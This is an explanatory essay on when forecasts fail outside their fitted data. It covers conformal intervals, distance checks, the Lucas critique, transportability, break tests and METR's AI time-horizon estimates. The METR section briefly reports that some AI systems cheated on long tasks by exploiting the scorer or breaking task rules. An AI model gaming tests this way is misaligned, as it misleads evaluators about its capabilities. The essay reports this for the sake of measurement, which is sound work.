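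So the area depends on how the modeller tested the method. In the example with a gap, leaving out one point at a time gives every point a nearest neighbour 1 unit away, so the cutoff is 1 unit and the method rejects 10.5. (Dividing by the average distance doesn't change which points pass.) If the modeller leaves out a whole cluster at a time, the nearest neighbours are 11 to 15 units away, the cutoff rises to 17 units, and 10.5 passes. The two results are consistent because the second test predicts each cluster from the other, so its error, which is probably larger, is a fair guide to predictions in the gap. Meyer and Pebesma show the same effect on a map with 500 training points clustered around 50 locations. The area there depends on whether the cross-validation groups are spatial or random, and random groups are inappropriate for clustered data like these.

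This seems the most useful idea in the method. We check whether the method has been tested on cases this far away, instead of whether the case is far away, and the answer comes with a measured error. But one odd training site can bring a whole region inside the area, so the CAST package also counts how many training points lie within the cutoff distance. And according to *waywiser*, prediction error often rises with the index, but not always.

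### Intervals that can become infinite

Leverage and the dissimilarity index give a warning separate from the forecast, so a user can ignore it. Conformal prediction can build the warning into the forecast interval. In the basic version, the forecaster holds back some cases with known outcomes, predicts them and lists the sizes of the errors. The forecaster then adds an infinite error for the new case, because its actual error is still unknown. For a 90% interval, the margin on each side of the new prediction is the smallest one that covers at least 90% of the list. With 99 held-back cases, that is the 90th smallest error. With only eight, the largest known error covers eight of the nine entries, or 89%, so the margin is infinite. If the new case arises in the same way as the held-back ones, such intervals contain the outcome at least 90% of the time on average, however poor the model is.

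Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues extended this to input shift in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). They give each held-back case a weight, $w(x_i)$, equal to how common such inputs are under the new conditions divided by how common they were under the old ones. After scaling, the entries on the list have the weights

$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_j w(x_j) + w(x)}, \qquad p_{\text{new}} = \frac{w(x)}{\sum_j w(x_j) + w(x)}$$

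where $x$ is the new case and $p_{\text{new}}$ is the weight of the infinite error. The margin is now the smallest one that covers 90% of the total weight. If $p_{\text{new}}$ is more than 10%, no finite margin can do this, and the interval is infinite.

Suppose a lender has held back 200 loans from fitting, 190 to ordinary earners and 10 to high earners, and opens a branch that serves only high earners. The 190 ordinary loans get a weight of zero. The 10 high-income loans and the new loan each get a weight of one eleventh, or 9.1%, so a 90% interval is finite, with a margin equal to the largest of the ten errors. With only eight high-income loans, the new loan would have a weight of 11.1% and the interval would be infinite. A finite 95% interval would require at least 19 high-income loans.

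If half of the new branch's customers are high earners instead, each high-income loan gets 19 times the weight of an ordinary one. For a new high earner, $p_{\text{new}}$ is 4.8%, so the interval is finite again, but it relies heavily on ten loans. A common rule of thumb puts the effective number of cases at $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, which is 38 here instead of 200. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) points out that this reduction in effective sample size makes the intervals' actual coverage more variable.

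An infinite interval is an abstention, and the forecaster should report it as "does not apply". Its advantage over a chosen cutoff is that the forecaster can trace it to a definite shortage of relevant cases at the required level of confidence. But the guarantee depends on two conditions. First, the lender must know or estimate the weights, for instance by training a program to tell old customers from new ones, which requires data on many new customers. Second, as *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) stresses, the relation between inputs and outcome must be the same as before. If high earners now default for new reasons, ten old errors are a poor guide to the next one, however the lender weights them.

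### A failure outside the fitted range

In *Forecasting Without Full Identification*, Shikhman, DiPaulo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to intervals when a method is used outside its fitted range. They used 1,000 simulated curves of a growing blood clot, each with five biochemical inputs. One input, the density of tissue factor (the protein that starts clotting), ranges from 100 to 10,000 in the simulation's units. The task is to predict the clot's size from minutes 30 to 60, using four measurements from the first 27 minutes and whichever inputs are known.

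In one test, they withheld all 141 curves with a tissue-factor density below 1,000. They fitted the models to 659 of the remaining curves, set the width of the 90% intervals on another 100 and tested them on 100 more. They repeated this with three different splits. The table shows the average results when tissue factor is the only unknown input.

| Model | Error in range | Error outside | Interval coverage in range | Interval coverage outside |
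|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.006 | 0.419 | 0.862 | 0.169 |
| Interpolation | 0.014 | 0.495 | 0.871 | 0.127 |

The neural network's error is about 67 times as large outside the fitted range as inside it, and its prediction intervals contain about one outcome in six, compared with nearly nine in ten inside the range. The intervals are based on errors inside the range, much as in basic conformal prediction, so they don't allow for the larger errors outside it.

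The study's figures also allow a rough check of whether a distance measure would have given a warning. Of the 141 withheld curves, 81 have a tissue-factor density of exactly 100, and each has a matching curve in the archive that differs only in its density of 1,000. When every input is divided by its full range, the two curves in each pair are 0.09 apart. In the study's ordinary tests, the median distance from a test case to its nearest training case was 0.195 on the same scale. A distance check would therefore have found an unusually close training case for most of these 81 curves and given no warning. On a logarithmic scale, however, the withheld densities take up half the range. The right scale depends on how clotting responds to tissue factor, which is part of what the model is supposed to learn.

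Shikhman and colleagues also looked for warning signs in a separate test within the fitted range, with all five inputs unknown. Their search method tries thousands of possible inputs and gives most weight to those that reproduce the early measurements. For the neural network, a poor fit between the best candidate and the early measurements was a much better sign of a failed forecast than disagreement among the candidates about the future. The chance that a failed forecast had a worse fit than a successful one was 79–90%, while the chance that it showed more disagreement was only 43–54%, about the same as random guessing. The candidates can agree on a wrong forecast because they all come from the same faulty model.

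The curves are simulated, and the withheld ones also differ in size and in when growth begins, so the test doesn't identify a single cause of the failure. It still shows that intervals with reasonable coverage inside the fitted range can be nearly useless just outside it.

### AI weather forecasts beyond local records

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for AI weather forecasts beyond past records. It compared four AI systems with the main physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. All five are ensembles, which produce dozens of possible forecasts instead of one. For each place on land and each month, the record was the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind from 1979 to 2021. The study scored forecasts for 2022 on the part of the distribution beyond that record. The score includes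 days when no record fell, so a system can't do well by always predicting records.

In forecasts of heat two days ahead, the AI systems' errors were 18–34% lower than the physics-based system's at the record and 55–62% lower two standard deviations beyond it. For cold, they were 34–41% lower at the record and 20–42% lower far beyond it. The results for wind were less consistent. Three AI systems did better at the record, but the fourth did 29% worse, and in forecasts ten days ahead, two of those three lost their advantage far beyond the record.

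The AI systems' large advantage for extreme heat needs careful interpretation, because only 28 cases in 2022 exceeded the record by two standard deviations, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave. The physics-based system predicted such heat more than eight times as often as it occurred, so much of the AI systems' advantage came from fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases themselves, one AI system did 18% worse than the physics-based one. The AI systems had also trained on the reconstruction of past weather that supplied the records, which may have favoured them. When Van Velthoven and colleagues checked the forecasts against a different dataset of 2022 weather, three of the four AI systems generally did worse at the heat record, though most still did better far beyond it.

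Zhang and colleagues had reached a less favourable conclusion earlier in 2026. They found that AI systems that give a single forecast underestimated record-breaking weather, with larger errors when records were broken by wider margins. Van Velthoven and colleagues reply that even a perfect forecast of the average would show this pattern. If tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38°C or 42°C, the best single forecast under squared error is 40°C, which is too low whenever the high reaches 42°C. This is a fair criticism of the test, but it doesn't show that the single-forecast systems could extrapolate.

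### Why the clot models failed and the weather systems did not

Part of the difference comes from what the studies measure. The clot study checks whether 90% intervals contain 90% of outcomes. The weather study checks whether one system beats another, which a system can do even if its probabilities are badly calibrated. Two of the AI systems predicted extreme heat more than twice as often as it occurred, and the other two predicted it only about two-thirds as often as it occurred.

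The cases also differ in how new they were to the models. The clot models had no example of low tissue factor from any curve. Van Velthoven and colleagues note that a heat record in one place may resemble ordinary weather somewhere else, and a system trained on the whole globe can use what it learned there. The atmosphere two days before a record may also look fairly normal, even though the outcome is extreme. Neither study isolates these causes, but *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret, 2026) includes an example that supports the explanation. When researchers removed all category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, it had no similar storms from anywhere in the world to learn from. It failed much as the clot models did, predicting mild weather instead of a category 5 storm.

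Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, give the general reason. A region without data contains no information, so any guarantee there needs an additional assumption. Flexible models such as neural networks make almost none, which is a strength within the data but leaves their behaviour outside it arbitrary. Extreme value theory supplies an assumption that holds for most well-known distributions. Above a high threshold $u$, the chance that a value also exceeds $x$ is approximately

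$$P(X > x \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \gamma\,\frac{x-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\gamma}$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\gamma$ sets how quickly extreme values become rare. The forecaster estimates both from the observations above $u$.

Suppose a river's flow has exceeded 100 units several times but has never come near 200, and $\sigma$ is 20. If $\gamma$ is 0.2, about 3.1% of flows above 100 also exceed 200. If $\gamma$ is 0, where the formula becomes an exponential, the share is 0.7%. If $\gamma$ is −0.2, the share is zero, because 200 is then the largest possible flow. A few dozen floods might not be enough to tell these values of $\gamma$ apart. The formula gives the forecaster a definite basis for extrapolating, but it can't make up for a lack of large floods.

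### Limits of learning what is unfamiliar

A forecaster can argue about the right scale for each of five inputs, but this is impractical for a photograph or a page of text. Researchers instead train programs to recognise unfamiliar inputs, which they call *out-of-distribution detection*. One approach is to train a model to estimate how probable each input is, then reject the improbable ones. But Tsakonas and colleagues cite earlier findings that such models often assign a high probability to simple inputs unlike anything in their training data.

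Their own method trains a forecasting model to flag unfamiliar inputs itself. The model turns random noise into a forecast in many small steps. They train it so that the path from noise to forecast is nearly straight for familiar inputs and crooked for unfamiliar ones, then use the crookedness as a warning. They report near-perfect detection on artificial data, images and temperature forecasts. But the training needs examples of unfamiliar inputs, and when there are no natural ones, they create them by slightly altering real inputs. A detector trained this way could still miss inputs that are unfamiliar in other ways.

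Theory suggests that some of this difficulty is unavoidable. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends results from 2022, Fang and Li (2024) ask when a program can learn to detect unfamiliar cases from familiar ones alone. They use a standard definition of learnable, under which enough data brings the program close to the best possible performance with high probability. They derive a condition that any learnable problem must meet and prove that several kinds of problem fail it. One obstacle is that an unfamiliar case can have exactly the same inputs as a familiar one, so the program must treat the two alike. The overstretched spring with a 3 kg load is such a case, unless the inputs include its unloaded length.

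Fang and Li also find that some of the conditions behind their impossibility results may not hold in practice, and they give conditions under which detection is learnable. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learnability, in which the amount of data needed can vary from problem to problem. That's encouraging for a developer who has millions of photographs and can keep collecting more, but a forecaster with ten annual figures can't do the same and wouldn't know how many were enough.

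### Distance in time

Every forecast of the future lies outside the fitted data in time. If the ten points in the leverage example are years, the rule allows a forecast for next year, with a leverage of 0.47, and rejects one for the year after, with 0.61. The result is the same for any ten-year trend, whether in the length of the day or the price of a new gadget. Weighted conformal prediction is stricter. If the date is an input, no past case matches next year's date, so all the weight goes to the infinite error and every interval is infinite.

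Distance in time therefore can't be the only criterion. In many problems, the forecaster can instead measure distance in the inputs that drive the outcome. The clot models predict up to half an hour ahead, but Shikhman and colleagues note that this isn't extrapolation in time, because the training curves also run to minute 60. The relevant input is the time since clotting began, and earlier clots cover that range. The Chicago test days in August 2016 came after all the training data, but their passenger numbers were typical of earlier years.

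Distance from the fitted data is harder to measure for a trend in AI test scores against release date, because the date is the only input. The forecaster can still adapt Meyer and Pebesma's idea by counting how often the method can be tested on past forecasts of the same length. Suppose the series has one point per year for ten years, and fitting a trend takes at least five points. The forecaster can then test four two-year forecasts, made from years 5, 6, 7 and 8, but no ten-year forecasts. Four tests are weak evidence, but they give a measured error for a two-year forecast. A ten-year forecast relies entirely on the assumption that the trend continues. Even the two-year tests cannot detect a shift in the relationship between date and score that began after year 10.

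## Testing the assumptions that distance cannot check

A relationship shift can defeat a method even on a case well inside the fitted data. Suppose that inflation in some country has varied between 0% and 4% for forty years, with an average of 2%, and that everyone expects 2%. When prices rise faster than people expect, firms hire more workers, so unemployment follows

$$u = 6 - 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^e)$$

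where $u$ is unemployment in percent, $\pi$ is inflation and $\pi^e$ is expected inflation. An economist who has data only on unemployment and inflation fits the line $u = 7 - 0.5\pi$. At 4% inflation the line gives 5% unemployment, so the government decides to hold inflation at 4% for good. Unemployment falls to 5% at first, but once people expect 4% inflation, it returns to 6%.

Inflation was near 4% in some of the forty years, so checking leverage or the area of applicability would not have revealed the problem. The line is now also wrong in the centre of its range. If inflation drops back to 2% for a year while people still expect 4%, unemployment will be 7%, not the 6% the line gives.

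The economist Robert Lucas made the general argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), and it became known as the Lucas critique. Fitted economic relations reflect people's decisions, and people take policy into account when they decide. Lucas concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models." The encyclopedia article *Lucas Critique* describes the models he had in mind. They contain the state of the economy $y_t$, outside forces $x_t$, random shocks $\varepsilon_t$ and a set of fitted parameters $\theta$:

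$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

Economists estimated $\theta$ once, then compared policies by changing $x_t$ and holding $\theta$ fixed. Lucas objected that $\theta$ depends on the policy too. As the economist Herschel Grossman explains, if people base their expectations on the process that actually generates inflation, the parameters of that process become part of their decision rules. In the example, the 7 in the economist's line is $6 + 0.5 \times 2$, where the 2 is the old policy.

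Dufour (1982) connects the critique with tests of whether a model's parameters are stable, and notes that instability often comes from misspecification, such as an omitted variable. Here the omitted variable is expected inflation. If the method included expected inflation, it would receive a value of 4 when every past value had been 2, and a distance check would catch the problem. So a relationship shift in one set of inputs can be an input shift in a larger set. A forecaster can sometimes detect a hidden failure by measuring one more variable, as with the spring's unloaded length.

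We can't tell from Lucas's argument how large the change will be or how soon it will come, and economists have disagreed about how much the argument matters in practice. If we treated it as a ban on predicting the effects of any new policy from past data, we would have to give up many useful forecasts. A forecaster needs a way to tell which parts of a fitted relation will still hold and which won't.

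### Marking where two settings differ

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, study this problem for experiments. In their example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where they can observe people but can't run a trial. The result is *transportable* if they can compute the New York effect from the trial and the observations.

The analyst starts with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, and marks every variable whose mechanism might differ between the cities. Leaving a variable unmarked means making the strong claim that whatever determines its value works the same way in both cities. If the analyst marks every variable, the cities share no known mechanism and the trial is of no use for New York.

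Suppose the treatment raises the chance of recovery by 0.3 in the young and 0.6 in the old. Half the people in Los Angeles are old, so the average effect there is 0.45. In New York, 80% are old. If the cities differ only in age, the analyst marks age and leaves the outcome unmarked, and the transport formula is

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

Here $z$ is the age group, $do(x)$ means that the researchers assign treatment $x$ instead of letting people choose, and the asterisk refers to New York. The formula weights the Los Angeles result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population. Applying the same weights to the effects gives $0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.54$.

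The same numbers can also have a different correct answer. Suppose nobody recorded age, and the researchers have only a test of language skill, which has no effect on recovery. In Los Angeles, the old score high and the young score low, so the effect is 0.6 among high scorers and 0.3 among low scorers. In New York, 80% score high. If that's because 80% are old, 0.54 is still right. But if New Yorkers learn the language younger and only half of them are old, the effect is 0.45, the same as in Los Angeles, and reweighting by skill introduces an error. The researchers can't tell which is true without data on age, and a distance measure would find the same difference in test scores in both cases. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability is a causal notion, not a statistical one.

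Another of their examples compares one place at two times, which is closer to forecasting. A trial finds that cholesterol predicts heart disease, so drug makers begin selling products that lower it. Suppose half of the treated patients in the trial had low cholesterol, and 80% of them stayed healthy, compared with 40% of the other treated patients, for an overall rate of 60%. If 75% of treated patients have low cholesterol a few years later, reweighting gives an overall rate of 70%. This is valid only if cholesterol's response to the treatment is all that has changed, and patients with a given cholesterol level do as well as before. It fails if the new products lower cholesterol without improving anything else that kept the low-cholesterol patients in the trial healthy.

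*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure that works for any such diagram. It splits the effect into smaller factors and checks whether the trial result for each one carries over unchanged or whether the factor can be calculated from observations in the new population. If neither is true of some factor, the procedure outputs "FAIL" and returns the part of the diagram responsible. Bareinboim and Pearl prove that the procedure is complete, meaning that when it fails, no formula exists under the stated assumptions. This is a clear form of abstention because the user learns both that the method doesn't apply and where the obstacle is.

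The simplest failure occurs when the cities differ in what determines the outcome and a hidden factor affects both treatment and outcome. The proof uses two imaginary worlds. In both, half of all people have a hidden trait, and when people choose for themselves, exactly those with the trait take the treatment. In Los Angeles, people in both worlds recover if they have the trait or the treatment, but not both. In New York, people in world A recover if they have both or neither, while everyone in world B recovers.

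| Share who recover | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, own choice | 0% | 0% |
| Los Angeles trial, everyone treated | 50% | 50% |
| New York, own choice | 100% | 100% |
| New York, if everyone were treated | 50% | 100% |

The first three rows contain everything the researchers can observe about recovery, and they are the same in both worlds. Any formula based on them must give the same answer in both, so it is wrong in at least one, and a larger trial in Los Angeles wouldn't change that.

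The age example fails in this way if New Yorkers of the same age respond differently and a hidden factor affects both who takes the treatment and who recovers. The algorithm correctly returns a failure if the analyst marks the outcome. But it can only check what follows from the diagram, so it returns 0.54 if the analyst overlooks the difference and leaves the outcome unmarked.

Researchers can sometimes find the effect in a target population even when its outcome mechanism differs. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that if treatment and outcome have no hidden common cause, researchers can compare people in New York who took the treatment with those who didn't. But this comparison requires outcomes from New York. Nobody has observed outcomes for next year's population, so a forecaster who has to mark the outcome usually has nothing to put in the formula. An extra assumption might still make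 the forecast possible. The impossibility results allow every variable to change the effect of every other, and Pearl and Bareinboim note that assuming simpler relations, such as effects that add up, permits more transfers.

The framework depends on the analyst knowing where two settings might differ, and analysts often know little about this. Even so, drawing the diagram forces them to commit to specific assumptions. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers tend to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", since a list of threats sounds prudent while an explicit assumption invites attack. A forecast that ends with "conditions may change" only names a threat, whereas someone can check an assumption such as "people of the same age respond equally in both cities".

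### Tests for a structural break

A forecaster with a time series can also test whether new observations fit the old relation. The economist Gregory Chow proposed the standard test, which has nothing to do with C. K. Chow's rule for abstaining. Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, asks whether $m$ additional observations belong to the same regression as the first $n$. When $m$ is small, the test statistic is

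$$F = \frac{(RSS_{n+m} - RSS_n)/m}{RSS_n/(n-p)}$$

where $p$ is the number of coefficients and $RSS$ is the sum of squared errors around the fitted line, first for all the observations and then for the old ones alone. If the new observations belong to the old line, adding them increases the total error only by about as much as the usual scatter would. A much larger increase suggests a structural break. With a single new observation, the test amounts to checking whether it falls outside the old line's prediction interval.

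Suppose a series has one reading a year for ten years. It rises by 2 units a year, and the readings scatter around the line by about 1 unit. After year 10, growth falls to 1 unit a year. The table shows how far below the old line a reading exactly on the new path would be, and how far below the line a reading must be for the test to signal a break at the usual 5% level.

| Year | Distance below the old line | Distance needed for a signal |
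|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 2 | 2.9 |
| 13 | 3 | 3.1 |
| 14 | 4 | 3.2 |

Growth has halved, but the test doesn't detect the change until the fourth year. A forecaster who made a four-year forecast in year 10 would learn of the break just as the forecast came due. With more scatter or a smaller change, detection would take longer.

Repeating the test every year also makes a false alarm more likely. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, twenty of them have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Successive tests on one series aren't independent, since they share most of their data, but the problem remains. *Monitoring Structural Change* (Chu, Stinchcombe and White, 1996) shows that someone who keeps applying a one-time test as data arrive will, with probability one, eventually detect a break that doesn't exist.

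They propose two procedures for continuous monitoring. One adds up the forecast errors since monitoring began and signals when the total leaves a band that widens over time. The other re-estimates the coefficients as data arrive and signals when they drift too far from their original values. Both keep the overall chance of a false alarm near a chosen level, however long the monitoring lasts. But the guarantee is asymptotic, so it requires a long original series, and ten annual readings may be too few. In simulations by Chu and colleagues, the delay before a signal depended on the size of the change, its size relative to the noise, and when it happened.

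All these tests need data from after the break. A passed test is evidence that the relation was stable up to the last observation, which is useful because a method that has already broken shouldn't be used. But it is weak evidence about whether the relation will break next year. If a series is short and has long gaps between readings, as with the scores of successive AI systems, a forecaster who relies on break tests alone will often detect a break too late.

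### When two curves fit equally well

Before any break occurs, a forecaster can ask whether the data favour the chosen curve over a reasonable alternative. Many things grow almost exponentially at first and then slow down as they approach a ceiling. Let $E$ be an exponential and $K$ the ceiling. The logistic curve, the most common curve with a ceiling, has the same early growth if

$$L = \frac{K E}{K + E}, \quad \text{so that} \quad \frac{E}{L} = 1 + \frac{E}{K}$$

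The disagreement between the two curves therefore depends only on how large the exponential is compared with the ceiling.

| Exponential as a multiple of the ceiling | Logistic curve as a share of the ceiling | Exponential divided by logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.8% | 1.05 |
| 0.2 | 17% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 5 | 83% | 6 |
| 20 | 95% | 21 |

When the series is at about 5% of the ceiling, the exponential and logistic curves differ by 5%. If the measurements scatter by 10%, nobody can see this gap in a handful of points. Fitting an exponential to data from a logistic curve also hides part of the gap, because the fitted growth rate is slightly lower. Eight or nine doublings later, the forecasts differ by a factor of 21. Even a close exponential fit to the early data therefore can't support the long forecast, since those data can't distinguish the two curves.

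The data can still support a short forecast. A user who can tolerate a 20% disagreement can accept the forecast until the exponential reaches a fifth of the ceiling, which is two doublings away. After that, the forecaster should abstain. Because the forecaster doesn't know the ceiling, the limit should be based on the lowest plausible ceiling that the data haven't ruled out.

Someone can always invent another curve that fits the past data perfectly and drops right afterward. If every such curve counted against a forecast, no forecast could be justified. To count, an alternative needs a reason to expect it, such as a limited number of customers or a test with a maximum score. A good reason can also support a long forecast when curve-fitting is inconclusive. A physicist can predict a pendulum's swing for the next hour from a few seconds of data because mechanics rules out most other curves.

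Agreement among models is much weaker evidence than disagreement. The simulated clot forecasts described earlier agreed with one another but were wrong, because they all came from the same faulty model. When a forecaster compares an exponential, a logistic curve and a straight line, all three might be fitted to the same bad dataset or omit the same coming policy change.

*Principle 10*, guidance from the London School of Economics (LSE), contrasts extrapolation with prediction in a stable system with a large archive of past forecasts and outcomes. In a stable system, good practice is to check forecasts against outcomes that the modeller didn't use for fitting. This may be impossible for an extrapolation, because there are too few outcomes or the system is changing. LSE asks modellers to acknowledge the limits of their statistics and to explain how any shortcuts might affect the results.

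Its example is the 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). For global temperature in 2100, the IPCC took the range that covered 90% of the climate models' results and presented it as a 66% range for the real world. If the errors follow a bell curve, the implied 90% range is about 1.7 times as wide as the models' own. The 66% came from the scientists' judgement of how far to trust the models, rather than from the models themselves. LSE praises the scientists for stating this judgement but notes that later studies of local climate and its impacts rarely carry the adjustment forward. Unlike a forecaster with only a fitted curve, the IPCC also had physical theory to support its models outside the range of past temperatures.

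### The broken-leg problem

All this advice encourages forecasters to look for exceptions, and there is good evidence that people find too many. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl described a case where an exception is justified. A formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg, so anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. But Meehl also reviewed about 20 studies that compared formulas with the informal judgement of professionals, and the formulas did at least as well in every one.

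Dawes, Faust and Meehl returned to the question in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). By then there were nearly 100 comparisons, and the formula matched or beat the professionals in almost all of them. In one study they describe, clinicians used intelligence-test results to identify patients with progressive brain disease. A simple rule classified 83% of new patients correctly, while inexperienced clinicians got 63% right and experienced ones 58%. When other clinicians could also see the rule's answer, the inexperienced group reached 68% and the experienced group 75%, but both would have reached 83% by copying it. Dawes and his coauthors concluded that clinicians who are free to override a formula identify too many exceptions, and that their wrong corrections outnumber the right ones.

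*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies comparing formulas with professionals at predicting health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and professionals in only 6–16%, with the rest close to ties. More experienced professionals did no better against the formulas, and professionals did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person.

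An average advantage of 10% is modest, and there were so many ties that the evidence hardly shows that judgement is useless. The evidence also comes mostly from new cases that resemble those the formula was built on, so we can't use it to estimate how often a formula fails outside its fitted conditions. But a forecaster deciding whether a case is outside those conditions faces the same temptation as the clinicians, because every case has something unusual about it and an unwelcome forecast gives people a motive to find it.

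Whether overrides help depends mostly on how many ordinary cases a reviewer mistakes for exceptions. Suppose 20 cases in 1,000 are broken legs, on which the formula is always wrong. On the other 980, it is right 80% of the time. The reviewer recognises 18 of the 20 broken legs but also sees an exception in 98 ordinary cases, and the reviewer's own forecasts are right 60% of the time. The overrides then gain about 11 correct forecasts on the broken legs and lose about 20 on the ordinary cases. If the reviewer still recognises 18 broken legs but sees exceptions in only 20 ordinary cases, the loss falls to 4 and the overrides help.

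The same arithmetic applies to abstention, with the fallback forecast in place of the reviewer's. A check that rejects one ordinary case in ten can easily do more harm than good, even if it catches nearly every real failure.

### Listing the assumptions in advance

A broken leg is a good reason to override because it is easy to verify and almost always settles the question. Most of the exceptions that people claim are neither. People also tend to think of them after seeing both the case and the forecast, when almost any detail can look important. The obvious remedy is to decide what counts as a broken leg beforehand. Before seeing the case, the forecaster writes down each assumption the method needs, an observable sign that it has failed, and what to do if the sign appears. For the examples in this section and the spring, such a list might look like this:

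| Assumption | Sign of failure | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Stretch is proportional to load | The unloaded spring is over 2 mm longer than when new | Withhold the forecast and measure the spring again |
| People expect about 2% inflation | The government announces a new target, or surveys show expectations above 3% | Withhold the unemployment forecast and use a model that includes expectations |
| People of the same age respond equally in both cities | New York hospitals use a different version of the treatment | Don't transfer the result; run a small trial in New York |
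| Any ceiling is far above the current level | Growth stays below three-quarters of the fitted rate for two years | Forecast no more than one doubling ahead |

The forecaster then follows the list, even when the method's forecast looks wrong or the sign seems unimportant in this case. This answers most of Meehl's objection, because the studies favour fixed procedures over case-by-case judgement, and a formula with exceptions fixed in advance is still a fixed procedure. The forecaster can also test the list on past cases by counting how often each sign would have appeared and checking whether the method did worse when it did. A sign that appears often and makes no difference to the error should come off the list.

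Listing assumptions works better than listing threats. In August 2016, few people would have listed a pandemic as a threat to a forecast of passenger numbers in Chicago. But a forecaster could have written down the forecast's assumption that people were travelling to work as usual, with a sign that it had failed, such as "yesterday's total was less than half the forecast". That sign would have appeared in a pandemic, a transit strike or a flood, without anyone having to predict which one. Assumptions with no sign that appears in time should stay on the list with the sign left blank, so that users know the forecast depends on assumptions they can't check in time.

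The list also has to be short, or its signs must be strict enough that they rarely appear by chance. Ten independent signs, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, will produce at least one false alarm in 40% of years. To bring that down to about 5%, each sign needs a yearly false-alarm rate of about 0.5%, but stricter signs respond more slowly to small changes.

A real broken leg will sometimes be missing from the list. A forecaster who learns that the professor is in hospital should not predict a trip to the cinema, but should still record the formula's prediction, the reason for rejecting it, and the forecast that replaced it. After twenty or thirty such cases, the forecaster can use the record to check whether the unlisted exceptions improved the forecasts or whether he or she was behaving like the clinicians.

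## When an AI system exceeds what a test can measure

METR's time horizon is the human working time of tasks that an AI system passes half the time. METR estimates it with a fitted method, though people often read it as a plain measurement, and the method's assumptions can fail before anyone extends the trend. In 2026, some systems passed or cheated on so many of the long tasks that METR had to decide how much of the estimate it could still defend.

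### How METR calculates a time horizon

The suite METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software, which take people anywhere from about a second to 30 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR times them. Software engineers typically make about four attempts at each task. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so successful attempts of 1 hour and 4 hours give 2 hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate.

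The AI system then attempts each task, usually eight times, and an automatic scorer marks each run as a pass or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry of METR gives a formula equivalent to

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of a pass, $t$ is the task's human time and $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is 50%, so $h$ is the time horizon. METR chooses $h$ and $\beta$ separately for each system, to make its observed passes and failures as probable as possible. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and equals $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

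With $h$ at 12 hours and $\beta$ at 0.6, which is close to METR's fit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the curve gives these chances:

| Human time of task | Chance of a pass |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

The 80% horizon is then only about 71 minutes. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote METR's original paper, lists several common misreadings in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026). A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean the system works unsupervised for 12 hours, since AI systems usually finish much faster than people do. It also doesn't mean someone can hand over any task shorter than 12 hours, because some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more.

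A list of assumptions for this method, like the earlier one for the spring, would have at least four entries.

| Assumption | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| The suite has enough tasks near the point where success crosses 50% | Only a handful of tasks are as long as the estimated horizon |
| A pass means that the system did the task as intended | Reviewers find runs that exploited the scorer or broke the task's rules |
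| Success falls as tasks get longer | Success rates hardly differ across a range of lengths |
| The human times are accurate | Few people have completed the longest tasks |

All four signs have appeared in METR's data.

### Too few long tasks

The method needs tasks that a system fails as well as tasks that it passes, as Timothy Lee explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). If a system passed every run, a higher $h$ would always make the results more probable, so the best-fitting horizon would be infinite. The right report would then be "does not apply", as with an infinite conformal interval. In practice, even strong systems fail a few easy tasks, so the fit returns a finite number, but those failures may be on tasks far from the crossing point.

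When Barry changed every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were at least as good on every task. The formula has a single slope for the whole curve, so a few surprising failures on easy tasks make the curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Many results on tasks of 20 to 100 hours would constrain the far end of the curve, but the suite has no tasks over 30 hours.

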